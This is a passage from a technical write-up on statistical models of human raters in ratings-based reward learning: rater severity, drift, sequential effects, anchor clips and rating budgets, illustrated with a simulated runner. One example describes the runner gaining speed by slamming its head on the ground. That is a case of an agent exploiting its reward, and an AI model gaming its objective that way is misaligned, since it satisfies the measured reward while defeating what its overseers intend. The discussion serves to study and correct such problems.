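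Differences in how people graded attempts also affected learning. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's equation to score millions of simulated attempts at a smaller, eight-card version of the game, then trained a separate neural network on each person's scores. The networks found the right cards on 3% to 100% of new boards, with an average of 63%. The simulated scores contained no random error, and a complete solution is the best possible attempt for anyone who rewards cards or features, so the difference lay in how people graded failures. People's familiarity with machine learning or the game made no significant difference to how well the networks learned from their equations.

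For the runner, a builder can represent such differences by giving each rater a personal quality,

Rⱼ(σ) = R(σ) + dⱼ(σ)

where dⱼ might be a weight for that rater times the wobble of the torso. Sachdeva and Boudol's corrections for particular questions and target groups work in the same way. These weights need shrinkage even more than the thresholds do, and the choice of features limits which tastes the model can find. Separate reward functions for each rater, as in Kharyal and colleagues' study, avoid that limit but share nothing between raters.

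The residuals, a rater's actual grades minus the predicted grades, show whether the extra term is necessary. If a rater differs only in how they use the scale, the fitted severity and thresholds account for the difference, and the residuals should show no pattern. If the residuals become more negative as the torso wobbles more, the rater probably cares more about wobble than the other raters do.

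The average size of the residuals is less informative. Kartáč and colleagues calculated two versions of the mean squared residual for each expert, scaled so that 1 means as much scatter as the model predicts. Because all the values were close to 1, they concluded that the experts used the scale differently but scored consistently. This is good evidence against careless rating but weaker evidence that the experts agreed about harm, because an average over all claims can hide disagreement about some of them. If an expert's ratings of drug doses were off by one standard deviation, and doses made up a tenth of the claims, the value would rise only to about 1.1, within the range of 0.4 to 1.2 that Kartáč and colleagues treat as acceptable.

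The most damaging error is to mistake a difference in taste for noise. If a rater values something the others ignore, their grades follow the shared quality R only loosely, so the model estimates a low discrimination for them and gives their ratings little weight, as if they were careless. Having raters grade the same clips twice separates the two cases. A noisy rater's second grades differ from their own first grades as well as from other people's, whereas a rater with different taste repeats the same unusual grades.

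## Modelling change in one rater's judgements over time

The rater models described so far assume that each person's severity, thresholds and discrimination stay fixed for the whole project. The repeat-rating study by Yu and colleagues suggests that people's judgements can change within half an hour. After a correction for the number of tests, 15 of the 45 workers who answered "good" or "bad" changed significantly in the second half, as did 27 of the 45 who scored from 0 to 10.

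The researchers also found that 41 of 45 workers using the 0–10 scale had averages that moved by more than 0.5 points, and 33 of 45 answering "good" or "bad" had averages that moved by more than 5 percentage points. Random error explains few of the shifts on the 0–10 scale. With the error of 1.3 points per score estimated earlier, the difference between two averages of a hundred scores has a standard error of 0.18, so fewer than one worker in a hundred would pass the 0.5-point cutoff through error alone. The cutoff for "good" or "bad" answers is only about one standard error, so roughly three workers in ten would pass it by chance.

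Of the 74 workers whose average rating moved, 48 became more lenient and 26 more severe, so no single correction would suit everyone. The significance test probably missed some changes, because it treats the two halves as if they contained different clips instead of comparing the two ratings of each clip.

Comparing the average ratings from each half of a session reveals little about how a rater's judgements changed. A worker who scored the first 20 clips 2.5 points too low and then held steady would show a difference of 0.5 points between the halves, and so would a worker who drifted upward by 0.005 points a clip throughout. A few practice clips would fix the first case but not the second. A single session also cannot show whether the new standard lasts until the next day. Yu and colleagues say that they did not address long-term change, and they repeated each clip only once so that nobody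 would notice the repetition. The robot's behaviour was also identical in both halves, so the study cannot show how watching an agent improve affects a rater.

### Four kinds of change

A rater's grades can change over time in at least four ways. Each affects a different part of the adjacent-category model, log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = a(R − s − bᵢ), and produces a different pattern of changes when the rater regrades old clips.

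| Change | Part of the model | Trace in repeated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Severity drift | s moves slowly with time | Grades of all kinds of clip move the same way |
| Sequential effect | s depends on the previous clip or grade | The same clip gets a different grade after a good clip than after a bad one |
| Warm-up or fatigue | a rises or falls | Good and bad clips move apart or together, and repeated grades scatter less or more |
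| A standard that follows the agent | s depends on how well the agent has performed lately | Old clips lose marks while the agent improves, and stop losing them when it stops |

Slow drift is easy to confuse with a sequential effect, in which each grade pulls the next one towards it. A rater who is lenient in the morning and severe in the afternoon will make similar errors on neighbouring clips, as a sequential effect would also produce. Comparing errors on clips further apart helps separate the two. Under slow drift, errors 20 clips apart are nearly as similar as errors on neighbouring clips, whereas a sequential effect should fade after a clip or two.

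The order of the clips also matters. If the rater watches successive clips from one attempt, as Yu and colleagues' workers did, good clips tend to follow good clips regardless of how the rater judges them. Showing the clips in random order removes this correlation between neighbouring clips.

### Letting severity drift

The simplest model of drift divides the session into blocks and gives the rater a separate severity in each. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, used five successive periods to model drift in people marking an examination essay. The raters drifted towards the mean. During the marking, team leaders received feedback on drift and passed it on, but a planned comparison with a control condition failed, which the researchers attributed to contamination. We therefore can't tell whether the feedback caused the movement.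 Even perfectly steady raters would appear to move somewhat towards the mean if we selected the most extreme ones using a noisy first estimate.

Short blocks track changes in the rater's severity closely but contain few ratings. Suppose a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.7 around its expected value, and we already know what an average rater would give each clip. The severity estimated from a block of ten ratings then has a standard error of 0.7/√10, or 0.22 grades, so a drift of 0.1 grades per block could go undetected.

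Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that earlier models estimated each period's severity as if it had nothing to do with the period before. People's severities at neighbouring times tend to be similar, so this wastes information. Uto links them in a chain. The simplest such chain is a random walk:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is a random step with an average of zero. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 grades, the standard error in the middle of a long session falls from 0.22 to about 0.10, because the blocks on both sides contribute. Someone who corrects ratings as they arrive can use only the past, and gets about 0.13.

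A random walk is slow to recognise a sudden change. With the same numbers, if a rater comes back from lunch one grade harsher, the running estimate picks up 36% of the change after one block, 59% after two and 74% after three. Allowing a larger step at each break between sessions helps. A random walk also lets severity wander without limit, so after 20 blocks its standard deviation has grown to 0.45 grades. If raters tend to return to a personal norm, a model that pulls severity part of the way back at each step is more sensible:

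sₜ = m + c(sₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

Here m is the norm and c is a number between 0 and 1.

Drift can be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 study of school tests. Essay markers became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is in the scoring business, and a student's total combines many answers, which dilutes any drift in the essay marks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that drift is serious in every rating project. Drift is a bigger problem for the reward learner than for the school, because the runner's clips change systematically while the rater drifts.

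### The previous clip, and discrimination that changes

The model by Mignemi and colleagues covers sequential effects and changing discrimination. For a single rater and a single question, its two time terms turn the adjacent-category model into

log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = a × exp(νₜ) × (Rₜ − s − ρRₜ₋₁ − bᵢ)

ρ measures how much the quality of the previous item changes the rater's severity on the current one. If ρ is positive, a good item makes the rater harsher on the next one, which is a contrast effect; if ρ is negative, it makes the rater more generous, so the good impression carries over. The quality scale should have an average of zero, because otherwise part of ρRₜ₋₁ is just the rater's ordinary severity.

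For example, if ρ = 0.3, the rater with a = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives a clip of quality 0 an average grade of 2.0 after another clip of quality 0. The average drops to 1.55 after an excellent clip of quality 1.5 and rises to 2.45 after a clip of a fall, with quality −1.5. The same clip's average grade can therefore shift by almost half a grade in either direction without any change in the rater.

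In a random order, this effect acts as extra noise with a variance of ρ² times the variance in quality, here 9% of it. If all raters see the clips in the same order, they share these errors, so averaging over raters does not remove them. A shared order can even make raters look more reliable than they would if the previous clip had no effect on them. Mignemi and colleagues derive a formula for the correlation between two raters' underlying impressions of the same item. With ρ = 0.5 for both raters, a quality variance of 1 and a variance of 0.5 for each rater's other item-specific biases, the correlation is 0.71 if they saw the same item just before and 0.57 if they saw different ones. Without any sequential effect, it would be 0.67.

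The other term, νₜ, raises or lowers discrimination according to the item's position in the session. Mignemi and colleagues estimate it as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, with a penalty on sharp bends. The curve can describe a warm-up, a steady stretch and then fatigue, but it is too smooth to follow an abrupt loss of attention. All raters share one curve because estimating a separate curve for each would require many more items.

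Their full model also gives each rater a random bias towards each item, which they can estimate because the rater answers several questions about the item. A clip of the runner usually gets one grade from each rater, so this bias would be indistinguishable from rating noise and a builder can leave it out. The model doesn't include slow drift in severity, but replacing s with a random walk sₜ would add it.

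In simulations with 30 people judged on 30 questions, including the time terms reduced the error in the estimated qualities by 15% and 19% in the two scenarios with changing raters, and increased it by 5% and 2% in the two with steady raters. The gains were larger than the losses, but the simulated effects were also very large. One of the five raters had ρ = 1, which means that a difference in the previous person's quality changed this rater's severity by an equal amount. The data also came from the same model that was being tested.

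The smell study is a better guide to what to expect from real raters. Mignemi and colleagues used data from 100 people in a larger study, each of whom smelled ten odours at home. They cut the original 0–100 scales into five grades, then combined ratings of how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odour was. Discrimination began at 0.86 times its average level, rose to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth odour and then fell to 1.05. For a rater with a = 2, the early rise would reduce the scatter of repeated grades of a middling clip from 0.76 to 0.67.

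The warm-up looks real, because the uncertainty interval at the first odour does not overlap those at the seventh and eighth. The final dip is less convincing, because in the simulations the estimated curve was least certain near the ends. The study also provides almost no evidence about fatigue after hundreds of clips. Each participant judged every odour on eight scales, so it is unclear whether raters warm up after eight items or after about sixty answers.

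The evidence for sequential effects is much weaker. One person's estimated ρ was 0.47, with a 95% interval from −1.09 to 1.91. Some estimates exceeded 1 in absolute value, but their intervals also included zero. Each person gave 40 grades, too few to estimate ρ precisely, whereas raters in the simulations gave an average of 540. The odours were also similar in quality, which limited how much sequential effects could change the grades. The 30 quality estimates listed in the paper range from −0.75 to 0.44, so even ρ = 0.5 would rarely move severity by more than 0.4.

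Mignemi and colleagues report that the model with time terms predicts best by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). Its WAIC was 9,646, against 9,660 for the same model without time terms and 11,159 for a simpler one that also lacked the item-specific biases. Nearly all the improvement over the simplest model came from terms unrelated to time. With a different assumption about how the odours' qualities were distributed, the model with time terms had a WAIC of 9,668, worse than the 9,660 for the model without them.

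In a second application, to dental students' interviews with patients, the time terms improved WAIC by 24, even though nobody had recorded the order of marking and the researchers had to use the order in the data file. All five estimates of ρ had intervals that included zero. A small gain in WAIC is therefore poor evidence that the previous item influenced the raters. To check for a real sequential effect, a builder could shuffle the recorded order and refit the model, which should make the effect disappear.

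### When the agent and the rater change together

Mignemi and colleagues leave to future work the case where the things being rated improve while the raters change, which is the normal case when training an agent. Suppose the runner's quality, R, rises by 0.5 each round, from 0 in the first round to 2 in the fifth, and the rater's severity, s, rises by the same amount. The probability of each grade depends only on R − s, which stays at zero, so the average grade is 2.0 in every round. The distribution of grades would be the same if neither the runner nor the rater changed, or if the runner got worse while the rater grew more lenient at the same rate.

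More ratings of new clips don't help separate changes in the rater's severity from changes in the agent's quality, because adding the same amount to both in a round leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Modelling severity as a random walk doesn't solve the problem either. It attributes most of any smooth trend to the agent, but only because the model's builder assumed that severity changes in small steps.

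Ignoring the rater's drift can also distort what the reward function learns. Suppose quality depends only on speed, one unit of quality per unit of speed. The runner's average speed is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the five rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each round, and severity keeps pace with the average. Within a round, a clip that is one unit faster gets about one more grade. Between rounds, extra speed earns nothing. If we pool all the rounds and fit a straight line, the slope is

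within-round variance / total variance = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3

The fitted reward function gives speed a third of its true weight. If the rater also cares about a steady torso, and steadiness shows no trend over the rounds, steadiness keeps its full weight. The agent would then sacrifice too much speed for steadiness. The drift lowers the fitted weight of the feature on which the agent improved most.

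Giving each round its own severity restores the correct slope here, because the model then compares clips within a round. This works because the reward function is the same in every round and because early and late clips overlap in content. The fast runs of one round resemble the average runs of the next, so their grades link the two severities. If every run in a round had the same speed, the grades could not link the severities of different rounds.

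The overlap tends to shrink as training goes on. In their experiments with simulated ratings, Kharyal and colleagues choose clips from the agent's 50 most recent trajectories, so early behaviour is no longer rated once the agent's behaviour has changed. The runner may still fall occasionally, but a late fall at full speed doesn't look like an early collapse from standing. A flexible network can therefore again fit lower ratings as worse behaviour when the rater has become harsher. Restricting the reward function to a few features strengthens the link, but only if they are the right features.

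### Anchor clips

An anchor trajectory answers the question because its quality cannot change. When the rater grades the same clip in rounds 1 and 5, R cancels out, so the two grades differ only because of the rater and chance. In the example above, a clip that got 3 in the first round would get about 1 in the fifth. If grades for new clips stayed flat over the same rounds, the runner has improved by about two grades.

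The grade of an anchor clip near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall, so a simple difference in grades understates downward drift, although the response model allows for this. A rater who recognises an anchor clip and repeats the old grade hides the drift completely.

The choice of anchors can create false drift. Educational testers call regrading old answers *trend scoring*. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how testers choose those answers, for example by taking equal numbers from each score or by matching the distribution of the earlier scores. For clips, taking equal numbers is risky if we then compare only the averages. Suppose the rater's early grades average 1.0 on the 0–4 scale, with a reliability of 0.7. Equal numbers from each grade give a set that averages 2.0. Part of the difference between 2.0 and 1.0 is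 due to chance, so a completely steady rater would give the same clips only 1.0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.7 on average the second time, and would seem to have become harsher by 0.3. Choosing anchors at random avoids this, as does fitting the response model to all the grades, including those of the clips that were not chosen.

Context is harder to deal with. An early clip shown as an anchor among late ones usually follows a much better run, so a rater prone to contrast will grade it lower even if their general standard hasn't moved. This may not matter much for correcting the late grades, since the ordinary late clips also follow good runs and lose marks for the same reason. It does matter for working out whether a rest or a reshuffled order would bring the old standard back.

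### Standards that follow the agent

Severity that rises with the agent's performance may follow a rule. A simple version gives the rater a running average of recent quality, M:

Mₜ = (1 − λ)Mₜ₋₁ + λRₜ₋₁, and sₜ = s₀ + κMₜ

With λ = 1, the rater compares each clip only with the one before, and κ is the same as ρ in the previous model. With λ = 0.05, the rater compares each clip with roughly the last 20. The standard is fixed if κ = 0, while at κ = 1 the rater gives credit only for doing better than usual. In that case, an agent that performs at a constant level will eventually get the same middling grades whether it performs poorly or superbly.

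A builder can test whether a rater's standard follows recent quality or has simply become more severe over time by showing the rater a batch of early clips late in the project. If the standard follows recent quality, the first few clips should get very low grades, and grades should then rise as the rater gets used to the batch. If the standard has simply become more severe, grades should stay low.

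Some learning methods take such feedback at face value. Yu and colleagues describe COACH, a method that MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, as using human feedback in place of the *advantage*, on the argument that feedback resembles the advantage more than it resembles a reward. The advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is now the state. Q is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in that state, and V is what it can expect there on average under its current policy. If a well-timed push-off has Q = 5 and the untrained runner averages V = 2, the advantage is 3. Once the runner averages 4.8, the same push-off has an advantage of 0.2. A person who gives feedback in this way praises the push-off early and barely reacts to it later, without any inconsistency.

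Fitting a fixed reward function to that feedback causes problems because the same state and action have two different labels. Both the early and late ratings are correct, but the rater judged the action relative to the policy at the time. A builder can either use each rating only to update the policy it was based on, or model the changing reference point, as the formula with κ does.

It is uncertain how strongly people behave this way when they grade whole clips. Yu and colleagues correlated feedback with three learning targets: the advantage, normalised Q-values and a ranking of the actions. They compared the two rating scales on each target and found no significant differences, but they did not compare the targets with each other. The workers also watched recordings from a single partly trained policy, so they had no changing policy to respond to.

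### Changing the grades themselves

Another response is to let the rating scale change during training. R4, the ranking method by Kharyal and colleagues, starts with fine distinctions between poor runs, which are all the rater sees at first. It later merges those grades and adds new ones when better runs appear. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to *response shift*, a term from research on patients' ratings of fatigue and quality of life for the way people recalibrate their internal standards.

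Their simulated rater judges a two-legged walker whose built-in score runs from 0 to 1,000. It uses 16 grades for the first 40 ratings, with ten of those grades covering scores below 200. For later ratings it uses ten grades, with only four below 200. The later scale only removes boundaries from the earlier one, so each old grade fits inside exactly one new grade and no old rating becomes wrong.

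If a rater's standard rises, a run that scores 150 may be graded "good" in the first hour and "bad" in the fourth, and merging grades cannot make the two labels agree. R4 would then pair the early "good" run with a later, better run graded "ok", and train the reward function to rank them in the wrong order. The simulated rater changes how finely it grades but never how severely, so the experiments do not test this kind of response shift.

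R4 tolerates random errors in grades, but this doesn't show that it can handle drift. In one simulated task, R4 with 80% of its grades moved by one, up or down with equal probability, did about as well as White and colleagues' older method with 10% moved. Kharyal and colleagues' analysis requires only that better clips get higher grades on average, and drift breaks this condition. For example, our rater gives a clip of quality 1 an average grade of 3.0 at severity 0, but gives a better clip, of quality 1.5, an average of 1.5 at severity 2.

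Taking all the clips in a draw from the same period should make R4 less vulnerable to drift, because the rater's severity at that time affects all of them and leaves their order intact. With this small change, the builder would have to renumber the grades in periods where some are missing, and would lose direct comparisons between periods. R4 also collects feedback more often at the start of training, so with ordinary draws a large share of the data would reflect the rater's earliest standard.

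In Kharyal and colleagues' user study, participants could also extend the scales they had chosen, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had given a 0. Old ratings stay valid when a scale is extended at either end, but not when a grade in the middle is split, because an old 2 could then belong to either half. A model that predicts a probability for each grade can still use the old 2 by giving it the sum of the two new grades' probabilities. The participants rated a fixed set of clips drawn from the whole of an agent's training, after as much practice as they liked, so their standards were less likely to shift than those of someone watching an agent learn.

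### Errors to remove and revisions to keep

Correcting for drift assumes that the earlier standard is the right one. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* says that measures of drift support decisions about scores relative to past scores, while rater models support decisions based on direct measures of inconsistency and inaccuracy. Schools have good reason to keep to a past standard, since students who sit an exam in different years deserve to be marked the same way. That reason doesn't apply to the runner, because nobody owes an early version of it the same standard as a later one.

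Ratings used to train the agent should be corrected for changes in the rater's severity, even deliberate ones. A rater may reasonably decide that staying upright no longer deserves a 3 now that the runner can sprint. That decision lowers the grades of all clips without changing which clip is better, and leaving this shift in the data devalues whatever the agent has learned. Predictions of next week's grades, and decisions about whether the runner is good enough by the rater's present standard, should use the latest severity.

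Sequential effects are easier to judge. Few raters would defend, on reflection, a grade that depended on which clip happened to come before.

A severity term cannot describe a change in what the rater values, because such a change reverses the rater's ranking of some pairs of clips. For example, a rater might reward speed for an hour, then notice that the runner gains some of it by slamming its head on the ground, and mark such runs down from then on. The later grades are better informed, so the builder should have the rater grade the affected early clips again, or at least give those early grades less weight. With enough repeated clips, the builder can also add a weight for head-slamming to the model, let it follow a random walk as severity does, and train the agent with the latest value.

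However, a tired rater who stops noticing the torso wobble late in a session shows the same shift in ratings as one who has decided that wobble doesn't matter. Asking the rater to grade a few wobbling clips the next morning, and to explain the grades, should show whether they were tired or had changed their mind.

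## Planning the ratings and fitting the full model

A builder should decide what to estimate before anyone starts rating, because correcting for noise, severity and drift takes particular kinds of ratings that few projects collect without planning to. For example, if no rater grades the same clip twice, no model can separate a rater's noise from real differences between clips.

| To estimate | Collect | Precaution |
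|---|---|---|
| A rater's noise | Second grades by the same rater, soon after the first | Leave a gap, so that the rater doesn't recognise the clip |
| Severity and thresholds | Grades of the same clips by several raters | Include poor, middling and good clips |
| Drift | Grades of the same anchor clips by the same rater in different rounds | Choose the anchors at random |
| Sequential effects | Grades in a random order, different for each rater | Record the order and the time of each grade |

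A repeated clip used to measure noise should appear before the rater's standard has had time to drift. In a session of 40 clips, a gap of about 20 clips is a reasonable compromise. Shared clips should vary widely in quality because a clip far from a threshold provides little evidence of where that threshold lies. Randomising and recording the clip order requires no extra ratings.

### A design that fails, and its repair

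Suppose a project has five versions of the runner and five raters, and each rater grades 200 clips of a different version. We cannot tell from the ratings whether a rater is harsh or a version is bad, but the fitting program will still produce an answer.

To see where that answer comes from, suppose version B's grades look one unit of quality worse than version A's. The program has to divide that unit between the two raters' severities and the two versions' qualities. It does so using the *priors*, the builder's assumptions about how large each difference is likely to be. If the priors give each severity a standard deviation of 0.5 and the quality gap a standard deviation of 1, the share that goes to severity is

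(0.5² + 0.5²) / (0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1/3

The program then outputs a severity difference of 0.33 and a quality gap of 0.67, and ten thousand more ratings of the same kind would not change this split.

Shuffling the clips so that each rater grades 40 of every version fixes this. The raters still cover 1,000 different clips between them, but their average grades now differ only because of severity, taste and chance. If grades vary between clips with a standard deviation of 1.2, chance contributes a standard error of 0.12 grades to the difference between two raters.

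Shared clips measure differences in severity more efficiently than separate random clips because the clip's quality cancels out. If one grade scatters by 0.7 around its expected value, 30 shared clips give a standard error of 0.18 for the difference between two raters. Each rater would need 88 separate random clips to match that. Shared clips are essential when shuffling is impossible, for example because a rater leaves before the later versions exist.

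Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, but warn that this is not enough. If one group of raters grades clips that nobody outside the group sees, the model still cannot compare that group with the others. A builder can check a plan by drawing a line between the rater and the clip for each planned rating. The lines should connect all the raters and versions through many clips, not just one or two.

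Benchmarks for AI models have a similar problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes LiveCodeBench results for 72 models on 1,055 programming problems. Only 88.8% of the table is filled because older models attempted earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems, so which results are missing depends on a model's age. Old and new models still attempted many of the same problems, whereas the five versions of the runner had no rater in common.

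### How many ratings per clip?

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. They simulated one AI model that answers as people do and another that deviates slightly, then tested how much data it takes to tell the two apart. When they measured a model's average distance from the mean human rating, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. But when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, extra items helped more than extra ratings.

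*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about how to rank systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test numbers close to 25.

The studies estimate different things, which explains much of the conflict. If N clips get K independent ratings each, the uncertainty in an agent's average grade is

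variance = quality variance / N + error variance / (N × K)

The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, so spreading a fixed number of ratings over more clips always lowers the standard error. With the early-training variances used before (4 for quality and 1.69 for error), 1,000 clips with one rating each give a standard error of 0.075 points, while 200 clips with five ratings each give 0.147. However, the distance measure used by Homan and colleagues needs an accurate average for each item, which only more ratings of that item can provide.

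Their simulation also spreads the worse model's errors over all the items, so a few items are enough to reveal them, but a real agent may fail only occasionally. If the runner falls in one clip out of 50, a 25-clip test misses the fault 60% of the time, however many people grade each clip.

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as coming from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They resampled real ratings, including those of 350 conversations that 123 people had each judged for safety. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, their average-error measure gave the clearest result for 25 conversations with 40 ratings each (p = 0.020) when they ignored who gave which rating. When they kept track of the raters, the best plan was 10 conversations with 100 ratings each, and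 the evidence was weaker (p = 0.032).

In a collection of social media comments, a separate small group of people rated each batch of 20. When Pandita and colleagues took these batches into account, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They tried only a few budget sizes, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

They also repeated the analysis with only five of the 123 raters, resampling these five to imitate larger panels. Resampling cannot show what a sixth person would think. Likewise, more ratings from the five people grading the runner give a more precise estimate of their own standards, but no further evidence about anyone else's.

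A reward network learns from many clips with similar movements, so it can average out errors without repeated ratings of each clip. For training, most clips should therefore get one rating, and a smaller set should get several.

### Spending 1,000 ratings

Suppose the five raters each give 200 ratings, in five rounds of 40, while the runner is learning. At the speed White and colleagues measured for ratings with two grades, 200 ratings take about 14 minutes. Yu and colleagues' workers needed half an hour for 200 slightly longer clips. One reasonable plan follows.

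| Use | Ratings | Different clips | Clips given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clips, one rater each | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| Shared clips, all five raters | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Anchors, graded again by everyone in rounds 3 and 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Repeats within a round, 20 per rater | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

Ten of the shared clips come from the first round and serve as anchors. Each later round adds five more shared clips, which can reveal disagreement about later behaviour, such as sprinting, among raters who agree about early falls.

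The 30 shared clips and the randomly assigned new ones estimate the difference between two raters' severities with a standard error of about 0.12 grades, if those severities stay constant. The 20 repeats estimate the size of one rater's error to within about 16%. The anchors are the weakest part of the plan. With ten anchors, the estimated change in one rater between the first and last rounds has a standard error of 0.31 grades, so the plan would miss many drifts of half a grade. Halving that standard error would take 40 anchors, which would add 300 ratings. Drift shared by all five raters, which might happen when the runner improves, is easier to detect because their average change has a standard error of only 0.14 grades.

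The loss of coverage matters most for rare behaviour. If one clip in 300 shows the runner slamming its head on the ground, a sample of 1,000 different clips will miss this behaviour 4% of the time, and a sample of 680 will miss it 10% of the time. A project that grades a finished agent in one short session can drop the anchors and use those ratings for new clips. If there is only one rater, the shared clips aren't useful either.

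### Choosing the number of grades

In White and colleagues' author-rated test, the agent learned better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. Three runs per scale are weak evidence for an exact upper limit, but arithmetic supports the general pattern. If perceived quality is normally distributed and the boundaries between grades are placed optimally, two grades preserve 64% of its variance, three preserve 81%, five 92%, seven 96% and eight 97%. The eighth grade therefore adds almost no information, and even a little extra confusion would cancel the gain.

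In tests with simulated ratings, White and colleagues found that more grades helped a two-legged walker, while a four-legged robot did better with two or three. They had set the grade boundaries by dividing the largest possible range of reward into equal parts, and suggest that this may be why the four-legged robot did worse with more grades. The choice of loss also matters. Kharyal and colleagues found that their ranking method stayed stable as the number of grades changed, while White and colleagues' method got worse.

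The best number of grades may depend on how many distinct outcomes the task has. When Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate a simulated robot arm, two grades worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or out, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open.

Five grades, each with a short description, are a sensible start for the runner. If raters confuse two neighbouring grades, the builder can merge the two later.

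### Choosing clips when most of them are bad

An untrained runner mostly falls, so few of its clips deserve high grades. If 5% deserve one of the top two grades, 1,000 random clips contain about 50 such clips, or ten per rater, too few to estimate anyone's upper thresholds well. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) attributes this imbalance to collecting ratings mainly at the start of training. Spreading the ratings over all five rounds helps if the runner improves.

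The builder can also choose clips that are likely to fill the rare grades. Kharyal and colleagues draw some clips from trajectories with high predicted returns and the rest from trajectories with lower ones. Removing both this way of choosing clips and their more frequent early ratings made little difference in two of the three tasks, so neither seems essential.

In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues selected clips by *disagreement*. They trained several reward networks on the same ratings and requested a grade for the clip on which the networks' predictions varied most. This finds unfamiliar movements quickly, but it can give raters an unrepresentative set of clips. After a series of strange half-falls, they may judge an ordinary run more generously. Contradictory grades can also make the predictions vary, and grading another clip of the same kind may then improve the predictions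 very little.

Choosing clips by their content biases any estimate that treats them as typical, such as the agent's average grade or the raters' usual level of agreement. It doesn't by itself bias the fitted rating probabilities, as long as the response model is correct. In the plan above, the builder could choose 450 of the 650 new clips by disagreement and draw the other 200 and all the shared clips at random. The chosen clips should still go to raters at random, or one person may get most of the difficult ones.

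Reweighting clips by their grades, as Luu and colleagues do, changes the fitted probabilities directly. With cross-entropy and an adjacent-category model, the builder can undo the change exactly. If grade i has weight wᵢ in the loss, then

correct threshold = fitted threshold + (1/a) × log(wᵢ / wᵢ₋₁)

For example, suppose each clip graded 1 counts five times as much as a clip graded 0, and a = 2. The fitted threshold between these grades is then 0.80 too low. This correction doesn't work with absolute error, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1.

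### Fitting everything together

The full model is the rater model introduced earlier,

log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = aⱼ(R(σ) − sⱼ − bⱼᵢ)

where a neural network supplies the rewards that add up to R(σ). The network and the rater parameters share one loss:

L = −Σ log P(observed grade) + Σⱼ [sⱼ² / (2τₛ²) + uⱼ² / (2τᵤ²) + Σᵢ (bⱼᵢ − bᵢ)² / (2τ_b²)] + a penalty on the network's weights and the group's thresholds

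Here bᵢ is the group's threshold, uⱼ is the log of rater j's discrimination relative to the average, and each τ is a prior standard deviation. The last penalty prevents the unlimited growth that Afsharrad and colleagues found in models that fit their training data perfectly.

1. Set aside two groups of clips, one for choosing between models and one for the final test. Keep all the ratings of a clip in the same group.
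2. Train the reward network with one set of thresholds for everyone, with all severities at zero and all discriminations equal.
3. Add severities. Define the fifth rater's severity as minus the sum of the other four, so that the average stays at zero.
4. Add personal thresholds, which average zero for each rater, and then personal discriminations, aⱼ = 2 × exp(uⱼ), with the u's adding up to zero. This fixes the scale. Any positive number would do in place of 2, which simply keeps the units of the earlier examples.
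5. For each batch of ratings, compute the loss and adjust the network and the rater parameters together. Stop when predictions for the first group of held-out clips no longer improve.
6. Add time effects one at a time: a severity for each round, then the influence of the previous clip, then changes in discrimination. Keep each one only if it improves the held-out predictions.
7. Repeat the whole fit from several random starting points and compare the results.

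With five raters and five grades, steps 3 and 4 add 23 free parameters: four severities, four relative discriminations and 15 for threshold spacing. Mignemi and colleagues advise against using a panel this small to estimate how much raters vary in general, and instead give each rater parameter an independent prior. Even if severities were measured perfectly, a standard deviation calculated from five people would have an error of about 35%. The builder should therefore choose the τ values from earlier projects or by held-out prediction. Setting τₛ to 0.5 would match the earlier examples.

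Step 5 uses *gradient training*, which changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is fast and fits easily into existing reward-learning code, but it gives only one estimate of each parameter, with no measure of uncertainty. Refitting the model to resampled sets of clips, perhaps 50 times, gives a rough measure, but it leaves out uncertainty about raters who were never on the panel.

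*Alternating updates* fit the rater parameters with the network held fixed, then fit the network with the rater parameters held fixed. This is useful when the reward-learning code is hard to change, and the rater step is quick because it involves few parameters. However, progress can be very slow when rater severity and behaviour quality explain the same differences in ratings, because each step can make only a small adjustment while the other set of parameters is fixed.

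*Full Bayesian sampling* draws many sets of parameter values that are plausible given the ratings and the priors, so it shows which parameters are uncertain and which trade off against each other. Mignemi and colleagues used it for their rater model, but had to design special sampling steps because the previous-item effect makes so many parameters depend on each other. It is rarely practical to also sample all the weights of a large reward network. A builder can instead fix the predicted returns and sample only the rater parameters, but this makes the rater parameters look more certain than they are.

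For most projects, gradient training with a few restarts is the best starting point. Sampling is worth the trouble when a decision depends on one rater's severity or on a small difference between agents.

### Settings for the reward network

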